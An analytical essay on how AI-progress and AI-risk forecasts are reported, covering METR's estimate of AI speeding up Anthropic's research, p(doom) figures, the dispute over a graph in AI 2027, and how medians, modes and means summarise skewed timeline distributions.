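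The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. It mentioned further down that the figure applied only to well-specified tasks. "A year ago" also describes METR's baseline poorly, since the baseline period ended in October 2025, just as the faster period began.

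The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but it treated a difference of a few hundredths as meaningful when nobody knew the true figure to within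 a few tenths.

The AI Futures Project needed the part of the acceleration that AI itself had caused, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7 times. The most natural way to get there is to treat the speed-up as a product of causes. If AI accounts for 80% of its logarithm, AI's factor is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74,

and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The other simple reading gives AI 80% of the extra speed, which makes 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. That does not match the published figure, but it would if the calculation began from the measured 1.9. So 1.7 fits the power formula without proving that the group used it. The choice makes little difference compared with METR's range.

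| Overall speed-up | AI's factor, as 80% of the logarithm | AI's factor, as 80% of the extra speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Repeating the calculation with the full range gives 1.2 to 2.4, but this still assumes the 80% is exact. If AI's share were 60%, a doubling would imply a factor of only 1.5.

Lifland and colleagues gave METR's range in their first sentence and made the next step conditional on METR being right. But the post's summary gives no range for the 1.7 or for the five-month lead over the *AI 2027* scenario that they derived from it. One of the group's own checks suggests that the lead is fragile. For a variant of their forecast, they assumed that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. That is the bottom of the range for November, so at the low end the speedup would not have grown in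 six months, and the five-month lead could disappear. At the high end, the lead would be longer.

When they restricted their main model to match METR's estimate, they kept only the simulated histories in which the speed-up was 1.7 in November. The model's other inputs still varied, but this restriction left out METR's uncertainty about the speed-up. Drawing the speed-up from a distribution between about 1.2 and 2.4 would have made the forecast dates reflect that uncertainty.

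Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took a similar shortcut, citing "a ~2x speed from more labour" as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already holds research back. This attributes METR's whole central estimate to labour, though Davidson acknowledged later in the post that some of the speed-up had other causes. A speed-up of 1.2x would be much weaker evidence against that view.

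In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this report, conveyed more of the uncertainty. Cotra reasoned that doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widened this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up were uncertain. Cotra then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power matter about equally, which means labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. To allow for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra raised the estimate to perhaps 10 times, and called it very uncertain.

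Cotra's range still started from an overall speed-up of 2. The figure of 2.5 to 3 implies that algorithms had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires labour to be 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast, and a speed-up of 3 requires it to be 16 to 25 times as fast, both before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 spans a factor of little more than two, but Cotra's steps convert it into a range for labour that spans a factor of about ten.

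## The authority of numbers in arguments about AI risk

METR's figures came from measurements, though people often repeated them without the error bars. In September 2026, millions of people saw a figure that was not based on measurement. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at over 10%. AI researchers call such a figure a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People outside increasingly heard it as a safety alarm, since almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

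The forecast also changed as people repeated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and quoted Hubinger correctly, but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years too early. Shendruk also listed a p(doom) of 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defining p(doom) as the chance of human extinction. Amodei had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

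### Why numbers carry weight in public life

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on numbers mainly when outsiders distrust them and are strong enough to interfere. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs, and rival agencies, railways and power companies then challenged the Corps' calculations. The Corps responded with increasingly uniform rules for counting benefits. French state engineers, who had more prestige and fewer critics, also calculated but left more room for judgement. Victorian actuaries, whose standing was fairly secure, told a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace an experienced actuary.

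Porter wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." He argued that people trust an official's figure because public rules limit the official's freedom to choose it. No such rules limit a researcher's choice of p(doom), so two researchers can look at the same evidence and answer 1% and 50% without either making an arithmetic error.

An AI researcher's guess, stated as a probability, looks like a number calculated by rules. Most of the probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure, and Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that listeners assume the same of an AI researcher's 20%. Valentine compares the researcher to a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later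 admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, likewise thinks that most non-technical people, including journalists, take Hubinger's 10% for an expert estimate. Both writers give their impressions of how people listen, which neither tested.

The economist Charles Manski calls overconfident policy analysis "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions few people would believe if they saw them. His standard example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what American bills will cost. In March 2010 it told Congress that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski recognizes that policymakers press analysts for single numbers. He repeats a story in which an economist offered President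 Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski would still have analysts begin with what the data imply under weak assumptions, usually a wide range, and then show how the range narrows as they add stronger and less credible assumptions.

Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which analysts contradict each other and none admits to any doubt. Published lists of p(doom) values come close to this, although someone who says 10% has already admitted not knowing what will happen. Shendruk's list runs from above 0% for Sam Altman of OpenAI to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. It does not show how firmly each person holds their figure or how they reached it.

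The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation for this missing information in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). They called it NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The table applies NUSAP to Hubinger's figure and to Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training compute grew from 2010 to May 2024.

| Part | What it records | Growth in training compute | Hubinger's p(doom) |
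|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The figure | 4.1 | 10 |
| Unit | What the figure counts | Times per year | Per cent, over a decade |
| Spread | The range around it | 3.7 to 4.6 | "More than", with no upper limit |
| Assessment | How far to trust the range | 90% | Not given |
| Pedigree | How someone produced it | Trend in data on past models | Personal judgement |

Funtowicz and Ravetz graded a number's pedigree from 0 to 4 on several scales. On the scale for data, experiments score 4 and educated guesses score 1. A p(doom) estimate would score 1, however carefully its author had thought about it. A low grade doesn't mean the estimate is wrong, but readers who saw the grade would be less likely to trust the estimate as much as a weather forecast.

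### The argument that nobody can justify the number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic, and reject each method in turn.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have tried comparing extinction by AI to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate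 would apply only to today's technology, which is not what people are worried about.

A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases when estimating a risk. Astronomers can work out from physics and thousands of observed small impacts how often an asteroid large enough to wipe out a civilisation should hit, even though nobody has recorded such an impact. Models of AI progress have no comparable theory behind them. Some are built on the assumption that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, which is a far shakier premise. Even a correct date for such AI would not show whether people could control it.

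Estimates of AI risk based on personal judgement vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) tried to persuade each other. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

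Narayanan and Kapoor think even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, showing which is better would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

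Those totals are less damning than they sound. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in much the same way and mostly cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about a thousand of them, those on events with a true probability below 1%, make any difference. A bigger disagreement shows up sooner. Suppose that one forecaster says 1% wherever another says one in a million, and that none of 300 independent events happens. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of that would be

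0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So a tournament on rare events could expose systematic exaggeration. The stronger part of the objection would remain, because the tournament could not show that skill at forecasting rare events in general carries over to forecasting extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who give 0% to something that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to guess high.

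The last, political step in the argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify it to them, and it can't do so with a number that nobody can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts, but not in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. In April 2025 they repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and added that the consequences of each policy are just as uncertain, including whether it helps or harms. They would rather governments made society better able to absorb shocks, for example through early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which should be useful whatever AI turns out to do.

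The two essays' own conclusions partly have the same problem. The 2024 essay says that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event. The later essay supports this judgement with reasons, mainly that a few tightly controlled AI systems would be single points of failure, but someone with a p(doom) of 10% also has reasons.

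### The argument for giving a number anyway

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended the use of numerical probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that people accept an engineer's description of a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 as "very unlikely", but the engineer then needs other phrases for landings on Pluto or in the Andromeda galaxy, which are even less likely, and a way to make sure that everyone understands those phrases alike. Whole percentages already provide a hundred shades of likelihood in an order that nobody disputes. A space agency might act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, and "unlikely" could mean either.

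Alexander argues that giving a percentage doesn't imply much knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unidentified process whose outcomes someone has blindly sorted into "heads" and "tails". The evidence behind these estimates differs greatly, but the number is the same because it describes only the balance between outcomes. Readers who want to know how much thought went into an estimate can ask the person who made it.

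Alexander also points to forecasters who have earned trust. If Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, an oil trader will do better in the long run with that figure than with a random one. The figure behaves like a probability in every way that matters to the trader, even if someone insists that it isn't really one. Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are held more lightly. He gave a 20% chance that AI would destroy humanity before 2100.

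A further argument is that people who refuse to name a probability still act as though they had one. Suppose that a policy would cost a twentieth as much as the catastrophe and would halve its probability, p. On a simple cost-benefit test it is worth adopting if

p/2 > 1/20, that is, if p > 10%.

A government that rejects the policy is acting as if p were below 10%, even if no one there has said so, but only if it decides by weighing expected costs and benefits. A jury, by contrast, applies a standard of proof, so it can acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor want a similar standard for laws that restrict freedom, so their refusal to act on a p(doom) reveals less about their beliefs than it would if they were only weighing expected costs and benefits.

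Cost-benefit calculations of this kind can also make a guess look weightier than it is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes the case for bringing mathematicians into AI safety. If they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is based on a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If 0.1% instead means a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the figure is about 800,000. Both figures convert a guess about the influence of mathematicians, which nobody has measured, into a number of lives.

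### Two people who both say "a serious risk"

Two advisers could both tell a minister that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe by 2050, one meaning 2% and the other 40%, and the minister would think they agreed.

In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, took this to mean a probability of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

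Alexander is right on this point. The policy that costs a twentieth as much as the catastrophe is worthwhile to the adviser who puts the risk at 40% but not to the one who puts it at 2%, and the word "serious" hides this difference from the minister. If the advisers give numbers, the minister can also look for a policy both would support. One that halved the risk at a tenth of the first policy's cost would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, which are hard to find without knowing roughly what the range is. But they also say a policy should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The cheaper policy would fail this stricter test if its only benefit were preventing catastrophe.

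The minister can't tell from the numbers which adviser to believe, and waiting until 2050 would settle very little. If there is no catastrophe by then, the adviser who said 2% will have given that outcome a probability of 98%, and the adviser who said 40% will have given it 60%. A minister who began by trusting them equally should then raise the weight on the lower figure from 50% to only 62%. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

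Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored more often. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause various losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. If the two advisers also forecast the smaller losses and gave different probabilities, a few years of events would start to favour one of them. But if they expected the same small disasters and disagreed only about whether people could control a superintelligence, their scores would stay level. Defenders of numerical forecasts are right that they can be scored, but possibly not on the point about which these advisers disagree.

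People can interpret even a clear number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. That seems a good reason to give the number and the words together, so that a listener knows how likely the speaker thinks the event is and whether they find that risk tolerable.

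### The argument over a graph in AI 2027

The dispute became more concrete in June 2025, when titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. By then the scenario's website had drawn almost a million visitors, and its supporting research included five appendices and the code for the simulations. titotal read one appendix and its code. Many of the objections concerned the model itself, but several were that its presentation made it look better founded than it was.

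The most embarrassing problem concerned a graph on the scenario's website, which showed a curve running through METR's time horizons to a superhuman coder in early 2027. One model's time horizon was twice what it should have been, and the two earliest models were missing. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. Worst of all, the curve had not come from the simulations, so readers who checked its fit were not testing the forecast. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. By then, Alexander had described it as the scenario's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted a version with a new AI model added and remarked that it fitted.

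Another chart showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. According to the fit, AI would match the best humans on it between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence. The simulations instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's dates ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed his choice. titotal first called the presentation a falsehood and withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought readers would assume the simulations used the fitted curve.

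The model's description in words also hid an odd property. In one version, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings therefore take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

in total, even if there are infinitely many of them. The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. One reader reset the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the likeliest year for a superhuman coder. The formula would have made this easy to notice, but the appendix described the rule only in a sentence. titotal also fitted two smooth curves to METR's data almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030 while the other had reached only a few months, so a good fit to the past was weak evidence for either.

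Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, promised to correct it, and agreed that the appendix should have explained how they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates. They attributed these problems to a lack of polish. They stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, though Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median significantly.

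Their main defence was that the model was the least bad one available. Publishing it showed people where the dates came from and let others find its faults, as titotal had just done. titotal offered no replacement and advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that this was hard without at least a vague idea of how likely various futures were. A defender who worked on AI governance added that doing nothing is also a bet, and that most people were underreacting to AI.

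Critics replied that a poor model doesn't become good because the alternatives are worse, and that some models have done more harm than having no model at all. One critic gave the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Another critic accepted the forecasters' intuitions as evidence because they had good track records, but saw a large difference between "these people find this plausible" and "existing trends lead here".

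Kokotajlo and Lifland have the stronger argument about whether to publish, because without the code nobody could have discovered that the graph didn't match it. But their argument supports publishing the model, not the graph, which seemed to give readers a lot of information about the model but gave them none. A label saying "illustration, not model output" would have been easy to add.

### Whose job it is to make the caveat heard

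Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the model depended on intuitive choices. He hesitated because readers outside the rationalist community, where people routinely attach probabilities to their beliefs, might dismiss the forecast as useless, though he thought it informative. He also suspected that he was rationalising. The temptation to leave out such a warning is common. If readers would trust a forecast much less after learning how its authors made it, some of their trust depends on not knowing.

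Alexander leaves it to the listener to ask how much evidence lies behind a number. Narayanan and Kapoor hold policymakers responsible for misusing probabilities. They don't want forecasters to stop publishing probabilities, but they want each one to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind it. Valentine puts more of the burden on the speaker, because lay listeners think they already know how experts arrive at probabilities and so see no reason to ask.

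Alexander's rule works among people who share his habits, and an official with staff and time can reasonably be expected to follow it, but it works badly for a post that reaches millions. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and many people still took his statement as a finding. The forecaster knows how the number was produced and can explain it in a few words, while each reader would have to investigate. So the forecaster should carry most of the burden, at least for the version the public is likely to see, and should put the caveat in the same sentence or on the same chart as the number. If journalists then remove the caveat, they are responsible for the omission.

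The public can still cope with numbers. *Dealing With Uncertain Futures* (Filler, Barkela and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviewed how people communicate models of the future, such as pandemic forecasts and climate projections, and found that lay decision-makers handle uncertainty best when it is expressed in numbers. Communicators often leave the numbers out, partly because they misjudge what their audience needs. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, 2025) reviewed the research on climate risk and also found numbers more effective than words, though a combination of the two may be best.

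These findings support Alexander's preference for percentages over "unlikely", and they probably apply fairly well to AI forecasts that come from a model, such as a range of dates. They apply less well to a p(doom). Epidemiologists and climate scientists base their projections on data and tested theory, so a reader who assumes there is a method behind the number is usually right. Filler and colleagues also found that researchers know least about how people with a stake in a forecast present its uncertainty in public, especially on social media, where Hubinger published his forecast.

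## Which number should stand for a skewed distribution

A forecaster can use the mode, the median or the mean (the average of all the dates, weighted by their probabilities) of a distribution as the date for an AI milestone. These are the same in a symmetrical distribution with one peak. Distributions of arrival dates are skewed towards the far future, so the mode usually comes first, then the median, and very late dates pull the mean well beyond both.

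### One forecast, three central dates

Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster describes the wait for some milestone with a lognormal distribution. The median wait is five years, and the logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation, σ, of 1. About two-thirds of the probability then lies between 1.8 and 13.6 years. The standard formulas give

mode = 5e^(−σ²) ≈ 1.8 years

median = 5 years

mean = 5e^(σ²/2) ≈ 8.2 years.

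| Summary | Date | Chance of arrival by then | Date after adding a 10% chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | May 2028 | 10% | June 2028 |
| Mode | November 2028 | 16% | November 2028 |
| Median | January 2032 | 50% | Late 2032 |
| Mean | March 2035 | 69% | Infinite |
| 90% quantile | January 2045 | 90% | None |

The mode and the mean are more than six years apart, and a forecaster could honestly call either one the centre of the forecast. The mode is especially easy to misread. The most likely calendar year for arrival is 2028, but its probability is only about one in eight, and 2029 is almost as likely. The chance of arrival within the first two years is 18%.

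Real forecasts can be more spread out than this. In February 2025, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, also had a median about five years away. Half of its probability lay between 20 months and 13 years away, compared with two and a half to ten years in the example.

The last column of the table includes a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, perhaps because it is impossible or because governments ban the work. This multiplies every other probability by 0.9. The new median is in late 2032, when the original probability reaches 0.5/0.9, or 56%. The 10% date moves by only a month. There is no longer a 90% date, because the probability of arrival approaches 90% without reaching it, and the mean becomes infinite because it includes an infinite wait. If the chance of never were above 50%, there would be no median either.

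A few extreme answers can ruin a mean even if nobody says "never". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Among those who were asked how many years it would take for the full automation of labour to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

The mode also depends on the scale of the time axis. An ordinary chart shows probability per year, which in the example peaks in late 2028. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the chart shows probability per doubling of the wait. The doubling from 1.3 to 2.6 years, centred on the ordinary mode, contains 17% of the probability, while the doubling from 3.5 to 7.1 years contains 27%. The curve on this axis is a symmetrical bell that peaks at the median of five years. The "most likely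 date" has moved from 2028 to 2032, though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. Quantiles don't have this problem, because stretching the axis doesn't change the order of the dates.

A mode can also jump when beliefs have shifted only slightly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9. But the level that the largest number of them considered most likely went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which sounds like a much bigger change.

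### The errors and decisions that suit each number

According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), forecasters can give a useful single number only if they know beforehand how someone will score it or which summary the user wants. Each of the three summaries is the best answer under a different scoring rule.

The median minimises the expected absolute error, which is the average number of years by which the forecast misses in either direction. Moving the forecast a month later reduces the error by a month if the milestone comes after it and adds a month if the milestone comes before it. These effects balance at the median, where half the probability lies on each side. The mean minimises the expected squared error. Squaring makes a twenty-year miss count a hundred times as much as a two-year miss, so minimising the squared error moves the forecast towards the long tail.

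The mode suits hit-or-miss scoring, which rewards only a forecast that is close enough, but the definition of "close enough" matters. In the example, if a forecast counts as a hit when it falls within w years of the event, the best guess is

√(1.84² + w²) years away.

With a tolerance of a month, the best-scoring date is still late 2028, but it moves to February 2029 with a tolerance of a year and July 2030 with three years. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves more generally that no scoring rule can reliably reward forecasters for reporting the mode of a continuous quantity, even indirectly. Right-or-wrong scoring works if the forecaster has to pick one calendar year from a list. Otherwise, a forecaster who publishes only modes can't build a proper track record.

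These rules also correspond to decisions. A charity that pays a research team £1 million a year until the milestone arrives should expect to spend £8.2 million, because expected spending depends on the mean wait. If it budgeted for the median, it would be £3.2 million short on average. If the milestone might never arrive, the charity would have to set a final year for the programme before it could calculate a budget. The mode suits a prize for naming the right year, or a story that has to place the milestone in a particular year, as *AI 2027* did. The median suits a decision where being a year early is as bad as being a year late.

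Preparing for dangerous AI is probably not such a decision. Suppose that each year of being unprepared after the milestone costs nine times as much as each year of being prepared too soon. Postponing readiness by a day saves a little money if the milestone has not yet arrived, and does nine times as much damage if it has. The best date is the one at which

chance of arrival = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%,

which is May 2028, more than three and a half years before the median. A planner who knew only the median could not work this out. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, the median would still be January 2032, but the 10% date would be August 2029, and the chance of arrival within two years would be 3% instead of 18%.

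The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same principle to score its monthly survey of AI experts, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that panellists often give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. For the 25% quantile, the scoring rule penalises guessing too high three times as heavily as guessing too low by the same amount, so an honest answer gets the best expected score. Some other questions ask for one point estimate and use squared error, so panellists do best by giving their mean. For a skewed quantity, such as investment in AI, answers to the two types of question are therefore not comparable, even from the same person on the same day.

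### A year for a probability or a probability for a year

"50% by January 2032" and "30% before 2030" are both true of the example. The second form still works if the event may never happen, and a planner with a deadline can use it directly. A government that needs three years from January 2027 to set up an inspectorate would have a 30% chance of being too late, even though it would finish two years before the median date.

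The wording needs care, though, because "by 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. In the example, the chance is 30% on the first reading and 41% on the second. The form also gives no information about what happens after the chosen year.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers both as a median year and as probabilities by fixed dates. On the main sample's forecast curve, human-level machine intelligence was 5% likely by 2030, 18% likely by 2040 and 50% likely by 2060. A smaller panel had also answered in 2016. Its median moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, while its probability for 2030 fell from 3.2% to 1.6%. The 14-year shift is more striking, but anyone planning for the 2020s had learned only that an unlikely event was now judged slightly less likely.

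With a skewed distribution, moving the median later can also widen the interval. If the median wait in the example goes from five years to seven and σ stays the same, the 80% interval widens from 17 years to 23. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that it probably would if the milestone still looked close. If it looked further away, the member said, the group might become less confident because the uncertainty would spread over more years.

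### Combining several people's forecasts

A headline median often summarises a group's forecasts. One common way to calculate it is to take the median of each person's median. Another is to pool the distributions by averaging everyone's probabilities that the event will happen by each date, then find the date at which the average reaches 50%.

Suppose that two forecasters hold the distribution in the example, and a third has the same σ but a median wait of 30 years. The median of their medians is January 2032. It would be the same if the third forecaster's median wait were 300 years, because it depends only on the median of the forecaster in the middle. The median of the pooled distribution is June 2035, and would be October 2036 with the longer wait. Someone who trusts all three forecasters equally should use the pooled median, because it is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of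 happening in their combined judgement.

The median of a pooled distribution is sometimes close to the median of the individual forecasters' medians. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published quantiles for three forecasters. Interpolating linearly between those quantiles and pooling the three distributions gives a median of about December 2028, while the median of the three medians is January 2029. AI Futures Project uses the median of medians for its yearly public survey, described in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

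LEAP's researchers do pool forecasts, by fitting a smooth curve to each panellist's three quantiles and then averaging the curves. This lets them separate the uncertainty within each person's forecast from the disagreement between people. But the panellists give no quantiles below 25% or above 75%, so the fitted curve has to supply them, including the 10% date a planner would look for. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that the results may be less reliable in those ranges.

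In the 2023 survey that Adamczewski reanalysed, taking the median of people's probabilities always gave a more concentrated distribution than taking the mean. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was better. Neither summarised all of the answers well. When asked whether machines would be able to do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of researchers answered near 0% and another near 100%, so any number in the middle would describe a view that few held.

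### How wording moved the headline in expert surveys

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for their predictions and randomly varied the wording of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of this survey, the latest in a series organised by the research group AI Impacts. The survey is now best read as history, but it shows clearly how much a published forecast date can depend on the question.

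Half of the researchers received fixed probabilities and gave the years in which a milestone would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others received fixed years and gave the probabilities. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the fixed-probability answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the fixed-year answers implied 34. The same gap appears in the raw answers, before curve-fitting. According to Adamczewski, researchers asked for the 50% date gave a median of 20 years, but those asked about 20 years gave a median probability of 30%, and the median probability reached 50% only at 40 years.

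The other difference was between tasks and occupations, with medians of 2047 and 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the 69-year gap, but the questions did differ in other ways. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

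Both effects were larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, when the median for all tasks moved by 13 years. Grace and colleagues explained that the 95% confidence bands in the published charts were narrower in 2023 because more people had answered, not because respondents agreed more.

The earlier date, 2047, has become the headline figure. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. Adamczewski proposed combining the two questions, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and advised against reporting the median alone. That would be a better headline than 2047, and Adamczewski is probably right that people will repeat only one result whatever the researchers do.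 But the combined figures don't show the 69-year gap between the two dates, which is the best evidence in the survey that many respondents had no settled view.

This problem also affects people with good forecasting records. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports superforecasters' answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and a follow-up survey. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. When the follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparable transformation, they gave only a 13% chance of it by 2070. The second definition is more demanding, so the two answers may be consistent, but a journalist could describe either as the superforecasters' forecast for AGI.

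### How three groups report their forecasts now

LEAP provides more recent evidence. It surveys the same panel repeatedly, which Sarma and colleagues think may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. The table compares how LEAP, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus report AGI forecasts.

| | AI Futures Project | Metaculus | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central figure | Median, to the month | Median, to the day | Median year, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
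| Range | 10% to 90% | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| Late or never | Not in the headline figures | Share after 2199, on the question page | Chance of AGI before 2100 |
| Whose forecast | Each forecaster separately | The site's users | The median panellist |

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Separating whether from when is good practice, but the condition is easy to miss in the post's heading, which reports that most experts expect AGI this century and gives 2050 as their median date. Many readers will take this to mean a 50% chance by 2050. The figures imply

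0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, around 2057 or 2058 if the probability rises steadily between the published dates. This date is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

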